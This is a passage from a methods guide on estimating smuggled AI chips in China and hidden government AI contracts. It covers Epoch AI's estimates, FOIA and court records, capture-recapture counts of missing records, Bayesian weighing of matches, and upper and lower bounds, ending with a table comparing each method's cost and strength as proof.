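| ChinaTalk, a newsletter, as reported by Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, as reported by Tom's Hardware | To November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts of chips | Not given |

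The first three are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, and a weighted combination gave 660,000.

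Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of the 282,000. US prosecutors allege that a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, but they specifically describe only about $510 million worth reaching China, as Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* points out. Megaspeed's chips may not have reached China. Counting only the $510 million and nothing from Megaspeed would reduce the total to about 59,000. Epoch's model accounts for much of this uncertainty by assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers were diverted, because prosecutors allege that most were.

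The estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody has measured. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10–80% for that share, but a footnote gives 10–60%. For the same known cases, the low end of the estimate is a third higher if the upper limit is 60% rather than 80%.

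The SemiAnalysis figure is harder to compare because it is in gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted it into about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, and a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so the range would be 2.1 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H200s to 3.75 million if they were all B200s. These estimates are too high if the 1.5 gigawatts include the rest of each server.

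### Information requests and court files

Government buyers may have to release documents they would rather not publish. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. A request works best when it quotes the contract number from the federal database and asks for the contract, its orders and its invoices. Agencies have 20 working days to respond, though many take much longer. The requester can appeal a refusal and then sue, as The Intercept did for the Pentagon's AI agreements.

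Invoices released under public records law can prove payment, which few other public records do. But agencies can withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information, so prices are often blacked out. The law doesn't cover private companies, and it is hard to request a contract without knowing that it exists.

Disputes sometimes reveal such contracts. In 2021 the National Security Agency chose Amazon for a cloud contract called WILDANDSTORMY, and Microsoft, the losing bidder, protested to the Government Accountability Office. The published decision gave the contract's $10 billion ceiling and Amazon's bid of $482.3 million, according to Poulson (2022), in *Militaries, Intelligence Agencies, and Law Enforcement Dominate U.S. and U.K. Government Purchasing*. The contract is missing from USAspending.gov, which listed only $92.3 million in total federal obligations to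 Amazon.

Records from criminal cases can be even more detailed. Court documents in one smuggling case, described by The Wire China, show that a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. It told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from North Carolina to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. The price was $180,000 per board. If each board held eight chips, that is $22,500 per chip, which is within the range Epoch AI uses for H100s sold in 2025, so the reported price is plausible.

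Court files can be cheap to read, at 10 cents a page for most US federal cases, but they cover just the schemes that investigators caught, and an indictment is only an accusation. Amounts in the same case can also measure different things. Prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, who owns a computer company, helped ship more than $300 million of servers to China, and that his company received over $176 million from two Malaysian firms. Adding these amounts would make no sense, because the first is the value of the goods and the second is money received.

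### Estimating what two lists both miss

If two people separately list the same kind of purchase, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many purchases both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one researcher finds 40 contracts in award notices, another finds 30 in court files and information requests, and 12 contracts are on both lists. The second list works as a sample of all contracts, and the first list contains 12 of its 30, or 40%. If the first list contains 40% of all contracts, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. In general,

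*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of contracts on both. Here that is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The lists contain 58 different contracts between them, so about 42 are missing from both. With only 12 matches, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 65 to 130.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a contract more likely to be on the other. In practice, large contracts are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 150 contracts, 50 of them large. The first researcher finds 30 large ones and 10 small ones, and the second finds 25 large and 5 small. On average, their lists will share 15 large contracts and half a small one. The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 15.5, or about 77, roughly half the true number. Applying it separately to large and small contracts would correct the error in principle, but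 with zero or one match among the small ones, the estimate for small contracts would be useless.

It also can't detect contracts that neither researcher could find. If there were another 150 classified contracts, the lists and the estimate of 100 would not change.

Estimating the total number of cases from the overlap between two lists can go badly wrong when the lists share sources. Epoch AI's table of diverted chips has 12 smuggling cases, its table of resold chips has six that give a number of chips, and five cases are in both. The capture-recapture formula gives 12 × 6 / 5, or about 14 cases in total, which would mean that journalists and prosecutors had found nearly all of them. Epoch assumes that they found only about a quarter of the smuggled compute. The overlap is large because some news reports described both ends of the same deal, so a case in one table was more likely to be in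 the other.

Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If one list names the reseller and the other names the software maker, a researcher may not realise that both entries describe the same contract. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 133.

### What a find or a missing record is worth

The formula for missing records assumes that false claims leave no record. But a cancelled award or a contract for something else can look like a match for a false claim, so the calculation must also include the false-match rate.

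Suppose 200 of 1,000 rumoured purchases are real. The records show 60% of the real purchases and wrongly appear to confirm 5% of the other 800.

| | Real | Not real | Chance that the purchase is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching record | 120 | 40 | 120 / 160 = 75% |
| No record | 80 | 760 | 80 / 840 = about 10% |

A matching record raises the chance that a reported purchase is real from 20% to 75%, and a missing record lowers it to about 10%. If the records showed only 10% of real purchases, a missing record would lower the chance only to about 19%, because 180 of the 200 real purchases would have no record, along with 760 of the 800 false ones. A match would raise it to only 33%, because 20 real purchases and 40 false ones would have matching records.

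A second, independent match of the same quality raises the chance from 75% to about 97%. If the better records had a false-match rate of 20% instead of 5%, a single match would raise the chance only to 43%. A researcher can estimate the false-match rate by thoroughly checking a sample of matches.

### Setting upper and lower limits

When researchers can't find out how much someone bought, they can sometimes work out the most or least it could have been. Budgets, electricity and chip supply set upper limits, while confirmed deliveries and payments set lower ones.

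In May 2026, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, and that no chips had arrived. The Korea Times reports that a congressional committee has since released records showing approvals for about 880,000 chips, including AMD's MI325X. On deliveries, The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s.

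Legal deliveries were therefore at least about 20,000 and at most 880,000. Nvidia's accounts suggest the number was near the lower end, since H200 shipments to customers in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Counting licences as purchases could have overstated deliveries more than 40-fold.

Comparing a buyer's purchases with its data-centre power capacity can show that it couldn't have used what it bought. OBON, the Bangkok company accused of passing on Super Micro servers, would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space to run $2.5 billion of them. It had no such space, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia objects that start-ups buy equipment before they have built space for it. That could explain a delay of some months, so a lack of capacity justifies an investigation but doesn't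 prove smuggling.

Export totals can be used to estimate the maximum number of chips smuggled through a single route. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reports that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, almost as much as in all of 2024. At $25,000 each, that would be 144,000 chips, so smugglers can't have moved many more than that from those deliveries. The number smuggled must be far lower if most of the chips went into Malaysian data centres.

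Supply figures set a tighter limit on possible diversion at Megaspeed. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is a rough upper limit on diversion, because some processors may have been in storage or in transit. The two totals may also count processors differently, since Nvidia has sometimes counted each Blackwell chip as two.

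Upper and lower limits are often so far apart that the estimate depends on how the middle value is chosen. For the NSA's cloud contract, Poulson took the point halfway between Amazon's $482.3 million bid and the $10 billion ceiling, which is about $5.2 billion. That figure depends almost entirely on the ceiling, since halving Amazon's bid would lower it by only 2%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two limits multiplied together, would be about $2.2 billion. Neither figure is a measurement, so a forecaster should keep the whole range.

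### What each method costs and can prove

The methods differ in cost and in how well they can establish that a particular purchase took place. These costs and rankings are rough judgements, and a good court file can be stronger evidence than a heavily redacted contract.

| Method, cheapest first | Typical cost | What it can prove at best | Rank as proof of a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower limits | Hours | That a claim is impossibly large or small | 6 |
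| Checking a document | Hours | That an award or order is genuine | 3 |
| Company registry | Hours and small fees | Who owned a company, and when it began | 5, with site visits |
| Court files | Days and small fees | Seller, price, route and delivery in one case | 2 |
| Customs records | Weeks and a subscription | That declared goods moved between two companies | 4 |
| Overlapping lists | Weeks | Roughly how many purchases are missing | 7 |
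| Site visits | Days and travel | Whether a company is at its address | 5, with registries |
| Information requests | Months or years, sometimes a lawsuit | Order, delivery and payment | 1 |

The easiest methods are worth trying first because they can end an investigation early. Finding a contract number from the wrong year, or a claimed purchase that would need more electricity than the country has, can save months of waiting for an agency's reply.
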